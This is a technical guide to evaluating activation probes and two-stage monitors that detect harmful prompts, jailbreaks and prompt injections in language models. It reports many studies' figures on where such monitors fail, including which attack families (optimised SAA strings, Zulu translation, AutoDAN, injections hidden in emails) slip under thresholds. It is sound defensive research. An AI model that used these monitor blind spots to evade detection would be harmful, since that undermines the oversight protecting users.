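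The experiment has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some rewritten prompts may therefore be nonsense that still resembles a harmful request, and the paper reports no human check. Second, the experiment has no condition in which harmful prompts are rephrased but stay harmful. Probes that respond to harm as well as phrasing would still flag those prompts, while probes that respond almost entirely to phrasing would miss them. An evaluator who repeats this check should test all four combinations of old or new phrasing with harmful or harmless content.

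The failure also reflects the training data as much as the activations. Every training prompt phrased like an AdvBench request was harmful, so the probe could use the phrasing as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples with the same phrasing makes that cue less reliable during training. When Kale and Vishwanath did this for prompt injection on six open models, the false alarm rate on conversations without an injection fell from 41–80% to 4–27%. On harmless text formatted like an injection, it fell from 92–98% to 3–16%.

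With the threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before retraining. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how the threshold was set. The same examples also improved a text-only filter, so much of the benefit comes from better data and is not specific to probes.

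### Step 3: Set two harmless datasets against each other

To check this, the evaluator runs the finished probe on two harmless collections and calculates the AUROC as if one of them were harmful. If the probe responds only to harm, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. A value well above or below 0.5 means the probe also responds to another difference between the collections, such as topic or style.

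In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried this with two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, one on an early layer and one on a middle layer.

| AUROC for separating | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful from harmless prompts in JailbreakBench | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless corpora | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at telling the two harmless corpora apart than at recognising harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe recognised harm. Its AUROC of 0.933 on JailbreakBench could not have come from topic alone, because the prompts in each pair share a topic. But it also scored 0.792 at telling the harmless corpora apart, so it was partly affected by where a prompt came from.

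An AUROC far from 0.5 between two harmless corpora does not always lead to errors, because AUROC does not measure how large the score differences are. Suppose a probe's scores average −10 on one harmless corpus and −8 on another, both with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts score around 20. The AUROC between the harmless corpora would be about 0.92 (assuming normal distributions), yet a threshold of 5 would produce almost no errors. The evaluator should therefore also compare the gap between the harmless corpora with the gap between harmless and harmful prompts.

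The shift between sources does seem to have mattered for the middle-layer probe. Its threshold flagged 1.8% of the harmless corpus used to set it, but 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench. Some of that increase is expected because those prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. For the same reason, the two corpora in this check should be about equally far from anything harmful, as recipes and office emails are. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not name their corpora, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.792 is due to a fault in the probe.

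### Step 4: Leave out one whole dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation, which Bajwa and Poesio used to choose a layer, mixes the prompts from all the datasets before dividing them into parts. Every dataset then appears in both training and test data, so a probe can score well by recognising the dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation prevents this. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

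LODOᵢ = metric(probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ).

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two procedures on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which were merged for this test. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with harmless instructions and emails. The probes were logistic regressions on a single token.

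| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation gave almost the same figure for all four models and hid the differences between them. Official test sets were no better. Their prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so they gave an AUROC of 0.997 for Llama-3.1-8B. When a whole dataset was left out of training, the drop in accuracy varied by dataset. With Llama, accuracy on one injection dataset fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% when the dataset was left out, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results for one model also don't predict those for another. The same kind of probe caught 98.9% of injections in the InjecAgent dataset on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

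Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that could recognise one of them could infer the label from it. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset from its activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Across five datasets that contained a substantial share of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training, so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation for the drop.

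Fomin tried to delete the information about the source by removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. This suggests that the signals for source and harm partly overlap, so deleting one damages the other. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore the source, improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

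Some of the gap in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets. Each dataset's scores came from a differently trained probe, and if one probe scores prompts higher overall than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks prompts well. David and Fomin later ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of harmless prompts, which gives a separate AUROC for every dataset that contains malicious prompts.

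Evaluators can also use a left-out dataset to compare a probe with text classifiers much stronger than a word count. When both were set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, Fomin's Llama probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. For injections hidden in emails and other documents, the figures were 60.4% and 27.4%. Llama Guard did much better on plain harmful requests, which it was trained to detect, catching 97.4% against the probe's 63.9%. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier from Meta, caught 48.5%. On this evidence, activations help most with disguised attacks, but only if the evaluator can tolerate false alarms on a few per cent of harmless prompts.

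The difficulty of this check depends on the datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, and when Fomin left out both, detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. An evaluator with several similar datasets should leave them out together.

### Why probes do so differently on the same benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found low detection rates, but some other probes, covered later with tests on unseen attacks, detect 96% to 100% of harmful requests from the same benchmarks. The threshold may explain part of the difference. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the true-positive rate at one fixed threshold. If prompts from a new source all get lower scores, a probe can miss most of the harmful ones while still ranking them above harmless prompts from that source.

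For example, on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training, but David and Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.809 for a similar probe on HarmBench, even without a suffix. The best threshold in Fomin's tests ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, compared with the default of 0.5.

A better threshold would probably not fix all of Wang and colleagues' probes. They also tested the probes on Dolly's harmless prompts, and in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval, for example, flagged 20.8% of Dolly and 16.5% of HarmBench. At the chosen threshold, such a probe does worse than random flagging. Some probes may fail because of how their training prompts are worded. ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists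 of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could learn to treat commands as harmless, and would then miss most of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training data probably matters more than the threshold. The table compares true-positive rates for probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each tested on a benchmark left out of its training data.

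| Study | Training data | Token read | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | Last token | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | Last token | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Fomin | 16 other datasets | Marker that closes the user's turn | 90.8% | 42.8% |
| Fomin | 16 other datasets | Last marker before the answer | 97.7% | 65.0% |

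Training on 16 datasets instead of two came with a large improvement on AdvBench and a smaller one on HarmBench. The studies also used different classifiers, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement.

Detection in Fomin's study depended on which token the probe read. Moving the probe from the marker that closes the user's turn to the last marker raised detection on HarmBench by 22 points. This may be because the last marker mostly reflects refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found, and models refuse most plainly harmful requests. A probe that detects refusal is less useful when the model does not refuse. On a dataset of injections hidden in emails, the same change of position lowered detection from 71.4% to 29.1%. On WildJailbreak, a jailbreak dataset, detection was higher at the last marker (85.7%, compared with 78.6%), so its weakness does not extend to every disguised attack.

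The choice of layer mattered less. Fomin's probes caught 43% to 46% of HarmBench at all five layers tested, from 19 to 31, when applied to the marker that closes the user's turn. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AdvBench, the middle layer was better than the last for Gemma and Qwen but worse for Llama, and no layer scored above 46%. Even the first layer gave 94% to 98% accuracy on the datasets used for training, so high accuracy on those datasets is, again, weak evidence that a probe detects harm. Replacing the instruction-tuned models with their base versions also made little difference.

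Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and for at least 99.8% of the prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but that the probes fail to use this ability. That is plausible, and it fits the evidence that suffixes asking for a classification improve probes. But they did not ask the models about the rewritten prompts or XSTest, the tests that exposed the probes' reliance on wording. An evaluator who repeats these checks can easily ask the model the same yes-or-no question about each prompt, to find out whether it makes the same mistakes as the probe.

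## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A probe scores each prompt, and the evaluator has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. The best threshold can vary widely between datasets, as it did for Fomin's probes, so a fixed default is a poor choice. It is more reliable for the evaluator to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold to match.

### From a false-alarm budget to a threshold

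The evaluator runs the probe on a set C of harmless prompts that were not in its training data. For a false-positive budget α, the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of their scores:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}),

where s(x) is the score of prompt x. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 5%, this is the score that 50 of them exceed. With a budget of 1%, it is the score that 10 exceed. The method needs no examples of attacks, so the threshold does not depend on which attacks the evaluator happens to know.

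Strict budgets need many calibration prompts, because only the few highest scores determine the threshold. If an evaluator sets a 1% budget on 200 prompts, two of them score above the threshold. On new prompts from the same source, the real false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. With 1,000 prompts, the likely range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

Once the threshold is fixed, AUROC may be a poor guide to how many attacks the probe catches. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, from 0 to 100%. A false-positive budget of 5% uses only the leftmost twentieth of that curve. A detector that caught no attacks at false-positive rates up to 5% and every attack above that would have an AUROC of 0.95 but be useless within the budget.

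Real detectors come close to this extreme case. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested one on Llama 2 against SAA, an attack that puts the request in a template and adds a machine-optimised string of characters. The AUROC was 0.942, but the detector caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Nearly all the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but slightly lower than the top 5%.

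### Calibrating on the wrong harmless prompts

The quantile method keeps to its budget only if the calibration prompts resemble those the detector will meet later. To test how much this matters, Tehabsim and colleagues compared four detectors that use a model's internals:

- MTK stores activations for 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. At each layer it ranks them by closeness to the new prompt, and it flags prompts whose rankings look unusual.
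- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those from known unsafe and safe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations of several layers.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on MTK's reference prompts.

They ran each detector on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. They first set every threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, then measured false alarms on harmless real-user prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's false-positive rate there was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The linear probe and GradSafe also went over budget on all four models, and HiddenDetect on three. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. (The twenty include a text-only detector that flags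 improbable strings.)

Chance explains only a little of this. With so few calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce a measured rate of up to about 9%, but most of the combinations were above that. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. For MTK and the linear probe, one cause is that 300 of the harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different ones from the same source, so they got low scores, which lowered the threshold. Evaluators should therefore avoid calibrating on the source that supplied the harmless training data.

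A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. The table shows this for the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Model | Mean AUROC | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% budget set on real users | Attacks caught, 1% budget set on real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
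| Llama 3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

After recalibration on ToxicChat, the probe caught between 40% and 71% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm budget and between 19% and 42% at 1%. The 41.6% on Llama 3 was the highest average any of the four internal detectors achieved at the 1% budget.

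### Coverage of each attack family

An average over attack families can hide complete failures on individual families. The table gives AUROC and the true-positive rate for MTK on six of the twelve families, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms on real users.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and optimised string) | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100.0% | 0.850, 2.6% |
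| Translation into Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (templates evolved by computer) | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR (rewritten by an attacking model) | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 0.981, 96.3% | 0.982, 93.8% | 0.985, 93.8% | 0.936, 72.5% |
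| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

Every AUROC in the table is at least 0.85, but the true-positive rates range from almost zero to 100%. The families that MTK detects poorly also differ by model, so it may detect a family well on Llama 3 but poorly on Mistral. The other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a true-positive rate below 20%.

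All the published SAA prompts contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set with 850 different requests. MTK again caught only 11.2% on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. When they removed the optimised string, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%, which shows that the string had kept the score below the threshold on those two models. The text-only detector caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% budget, because the strings are so improbable as text. It did poorly on fluent attacks and caught at most a quarter of attacks on average, so it is useful only alongside a probe.

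A low true-positive rate can come from a threshold that is too strict or from a detector that ranks prompts poorly, and AUROC helps to tell which. MTK ranks SAA prompts well on Llama 3, so the problem is the threshold, and allowing slightly more false alarms may solve it. The linear probe's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 is only 0.586, close to guessing, so no threshold will help. The probe needs different training data or another layer.

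Better reference data can close a gap, though sometimes with a drawback. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, then recalibrated the threshold. As a control, they swapped in ordinary harmful prompts. Each figure is an average over three versions of the reference set.

| Model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA-like prompts added | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, SAA-like prompts added |
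|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, reaching full coverage of SAA lowered average coverage of the other attacks by 6 or 7 points. On Llama 2, that average did not fall compared with the control. On Mistral, adding the new prompts made everything worse, probably because MTK flags unusual rankings and the prompts altered what counted as usual. The experiment tested only MTK. A logistic regression uses its examples differently, so adding an attack family to its training data may have a smaller side effect or none.

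Even a random redraw of the reference prompts can change how many attacks are caught. On Mistral, the share of SAA prompts caught ranged from 0% to 100% across redraws, although the average AUROC hardly changed. The random seeds that MTK's developers chose gave the highest average AUROC of 50 runs on three models and the second highest on Llama 2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why. Because a result from one draw isn't enough, an evaluator should repeat the calibration and the test with several samples of reference or training prompts and report the spread for each family.

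These results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, and from attackers who reused published prompts without trying to evade the detector. Performance could be better on larger models and worse against a determined attacker. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models, so the comparison is not a fair ranking of methods. A missed prompt is also not always a successful attack. The researchers read 40 answers that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful, and only three gave help that someone could act on.

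### Why most alarms are false

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce more false alarms than caught attacks, because real traffic contains far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 0.1% of them are attacks (an invented figure, since the true share varies and is hard to measure). A probe that catches 41.6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% would catch about 416 attacks and flag about 9,990 harmless prompts.

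- Of the 1,000 attacks, the probe flags 416.
- Of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it flags 9,990.
- Of the 10,406 alarms, 416 are real, or about 4%.

In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks,

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. In this example, a perfect true-positive rate would raise that share only to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. The problem doesn't show up on a typical test set, which contains roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. With equal numbers, 98% of the same probe's alarms would be real.

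The linear probe on Llama 3 flagged only 0.4% of the harmless test prompts, although its threshold was set to flag 1%. At a rate of 0.4%, about 9% of alarms would be real. But the probe flagged just two of 500 harmless prompts, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from 1%. Measuring rates as low as 0.04% takes tens of thousands of harmless prompts, which few academic studies have.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what is done with flagged prompts. Wrongly refusing ten thousand requests would annoy users, and having people review ten thousand cases would take weeks. Sending one prompt in a hundred to a slower, more accurate classifier adds little computation, so developers who build monitors for deployment usually make the probe the first of two stages.

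### Probes built for deployed systems

McKenzie and colleagues tested such a first stage on high-stakes conversations. Their probes read activations that Llama-3.3-70B already computes when it answers, so they use about a millionth of the compute of a separate language model used as a monitor. The probes' mean AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was above 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither is suitable for use alone where false alarms affect users directly, but that a probe could serve as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%.

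In the two-stage system, a language model checks the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages the model's score with the probe's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking all of them. This selection rule suits the test sets because half of their conversations are high-stakes, which puts the uncertain cases near the median. In real traffic with few high-stakes conversations, the median would fall among ordinary harmless ones, and a developer would need a different rule for selecting which conversations to check.

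Kramár and colleagues designed their Gemini probes for traffic in which attacks are rare, and set the threshold differently, choosing the one with the lowest weighted average of all error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic, such as a programmer's request, had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions, such as one about a famous data breach, 2. The table compares the probe they selected, which uses attention within a sliding window, with two Gemini models prompted to classify the same text.

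| Error rate | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Harmless long-running security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

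The probe was nearly as accurate overall and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But its false-positive rate varied sixteenfold across types of harmless text, so a single rate for "harmless prompts" means little without a description of the prompts.

Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Flash in a system that accepts prompts scoring below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. According to the paper, these findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

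Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from live traffic for a monitor of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation, including while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both taken before conversion to probabilities.

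The researchers ran this system on production traffic for a month from December 2025 in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it, so the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. For every million prompts, that means 55,000 extra checks and 500 refusals. Some of those 500 may have been real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%, but the paper does not report how many were.

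Probes need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The whole two-stage system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of running Claude Opus 4 at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

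An earlier two-stage version, with a small language model in place of the probe, refused less traffic (0.036% rather than 0.05%) but used eight times as much compute. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The 0.05% rate is not comparable with the false-alarm budgets in *Beyond AUROC*, because most conversations are irrelevant to a monitor for a few kinds of weapon, while a general jailbreak detector has to assess all of them.

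A second stage cannot catch attacks that the probe lets through, so the first threshold has to be low. Kramár and colleagues' system has a further risk at the upper threshold, because there the probe alone can flag a prompt. In Anthropic's system, every refusal requires the second classifier's score.

Developers have also started to use probes for cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are hardest to tell apart. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced in February 2026 that Anthropic had added probes for cyber misuse to its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6. They warned that blocking suspicious traffic in real time would hinder some legitimate research.

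The choice of threshold is partly a policy decision. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers, which may include probes, to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update led the system to hand about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. The definition of harm can also change. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, and part of the drop came from now allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities.

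### A probe that evaluates and a probe that guards

Unlike a developer who uses a probe to guard traffic, an evaluator who uses one to study a model knows which test prompts are attacks, and a false alarm in the evaluator's tests harms nobody. The base-rate calculation therefore does not apply to the evaluator's own results, though it does apply to any claim that the probe would work as a monitor. Compute is also hardly a constraint for the evaluator, who can run several probes on every prompt and repeat the test with new training samples.

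The two uses also need different calibration prompts. A guard needs a sample of the traffic it will monitor, including long documents and languages other than English. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model detects harm in a Zulu request should compare it with harmless requests in Zulu. If the calibration prompts are all in English, a high or low score may reflect only the language of the request.

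For each attack family, the evaluator should report AUROC and the true-positive rate at false-positive budgets of 1% and 5%, and state which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold. The evaluator has to measure the false-positive rate on a separate set of harmless prompts, because the threshold is chosen to make the rate on the calibration set match the budget. Scores can shift between checkpoints even if the ranking of prompts stays the same, so each checkpoint needs its own threshold.

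## Testing on attacks the probe has not seen, and comparing with the refusal score

Evaluators test how well a harmfulness probe generalises by using attack families that are absent from its training data. The claim that internal signals generalise better than refusal may be about detection, meaning that the probe flags new attacks that get past the model's refusal. It may instead be about forecasting, meaning that an internal score on known tests predicts how often new attacks will succeed better than the refusal score on the same tests does. Good detection would justify running a probe on every prompt, while good forecasting would justify reporting an internal score for a model before new attacks are invented. Most published tests concern detection, and none appears to test forecasting directly.

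### Counting successful attacks separately

Counting attacks that the model would have refused anyway can overstate a probe's detection rate. In an invented example, an evaluator runs 400 attacks from new families. The model refuses 300 and complies with 100, and the probe flags 240 of the refused attacks and 45 of the successful ones.

| | Probe flags | Probe does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
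| Model refuses | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Model complies | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 285 | 115 | 400 |

The probe detected 285 of the 400 attacks, or 71%. But it complements the benchmark only on attacks where the model complied, and it caught 45% of those.

- **Refused and flagged (240).** The probe duplicates the refusal. It could serve as a backup if fine-tuning later weakened refusal.
- **Refused but not flagged (60).** The probe is weak on these prompts, or the model refused for a reason other than harm, such as a resemblance to known jailbreaks. The misses do no damage as long as refusal holds.
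- **Complied and flagged (45).** The model's activations contained a sign of harm that did not lead to refusal. A developer could try to strengthen that link. The evaluator should also read some of the answers, because the judge may have mistaken harmless ones for compliance.
- **Complied and not flagged (55).** Neither check caught these attacks. Either the model did not represent the harm, or the probe read the wrong token or layer, so the next step is to try other positions and a text classifier.

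The overall detection rate also depends on how often the model refuses. If the probe flagged 80% of refused attacks and 45% of successful ones, it would detect 78% of all attacks on a model that refused 380 of the 400, but 54% on a model that refused 100. Overall detection rates are therefore not comparable between models. The 45% is also hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report real figures for such a table in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They put the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into jailbreak templates and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with 27. Their internal score comes from attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, rather than from the residual stream. They insert three extra vectors near the start of the prompt, measure how strongly the last token attends to them, and pass the result to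 a classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless requests.

| False alarms on harmless prompts | Failed attacks flagged | Successful attacks flagged | All attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 35% |
| 11.1% | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 67% |

The score did separate harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC of 0.936 for plain requests and 0.803 for requests in templates. But its AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), so successful attacks mostly scored lower than failed ones. Some reversal is expected if the model refuses because it detects harm, since attacks will then tend to succeed when it detects harm least strongly.

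This is a problem for a guard that blocks prompts with high scores, but an evaluator can use it. Since every prompt in the test is harmful, an unusually low harmfulness score is a sign that the model may comply. Used this way, the score predicts compliance with an AUROC of 0.78.

The evidence comes from a small number of successful attacks, as labelled by automated judges. Of the 27 answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful, a second judge agreed on only 14, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220. When Luo and colleagues computed both the score and the answers with Qwen, the AUROC was 0.078, based on ten successes. With Mistral, which complied with 68% of the plain requests, the AUROC was 0.470, close to chance.

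### Whether signs of harm survive a successful jailbreak

Low scores on successful attacks could mean that these attacks remove the signs of harm from the activations, or that the score misses signs that are still there. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the signs persist. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept those that succeeded even though the model refused the plain request, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They then measured how strongly components of the middle layers push activations along the refusal direction. Under successful attacks, the average strength was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. However, this measure counts a push away from refusal as much as a push towards it.

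Their detection results are more informative. Yin and colleagues built a detector that adds up the readings of the components that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, with no further training. They tested it on ten datasets, each half harmful and half harmless, and compared it with the model's own refusals. The measure is macro-F1, where

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

for true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the harmless class, and 1 is perfect. WildJailbreak and SALAD-Bench consist of disguised attacks and harmless counterparts.

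| Model | All ten: refusals | All ten: detector | WildJailbreak: refusals | WildJailbreak: detector | SALAD-Bench: refusals | SALAD-Bench: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.515 | 0.886 | 0.270 | 0.976 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 | 0.574 | 0.837 | 0.393 | 0.941 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 0.552 | 0.854 | 0.415 | 0.966 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.581 | 0.649 |
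| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.483 | 0.907 | 0.437 | 0.985 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.606 | 0.884 | 0.322 | 0.986 |

These figures cover all harmful prompts, whether or not the model refused them. If a model seldom refuses, we can still use them to estimate roughly what share of the unrefused harmful prompts the detector catches. If Qwen-7B refused almost no harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, its macro-F1 of 0.483 means that it refused only about 15% of the harmful ones. The detector's macro-F1 of 0.907 means that it missed at most 19% of the harmful prompts, so it must have flagged more than three quarters of the harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

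This strongly supports persistence, at least in models whose refusals are weak. However, the detector's false-positive rate could have been anywhere up to 19%, depending on how its errors divide between the classes. On Llama 2, which refused most of WildJailbreak, the detector did no better than the model's own refusals.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) similarly reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce different activations in base models and in a Llama model without its safety behaviour, so the difference does not depend on refusal. But it could still come from how the prompts are worded rather than whether they are harmful.

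### Where final-token probes lose the request

A sign of harm can remain somewhere in the model but be absent from the activation that a probe reads. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final token of plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested them on unseen requests from SORRY-Bench, first in plain form and then as 900 prompts wrapped in jailbreak templates from HarmBench.

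| Model | Plain requests flagged | Wrapped requests flagged | Wrapped requests missed | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 250 | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 118 | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 328 | 36.0% |

The probes missed about 5% of the plain requests but 13% to 36% of the wrapped ones. They flagged 96% to 100% of HarmBench's plain requests and at least 99% of AdvBench's, so unfamiliar sources do not explain the misses on wrapped requests. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the false-positive rate on XSTest was already 23% to 36%.

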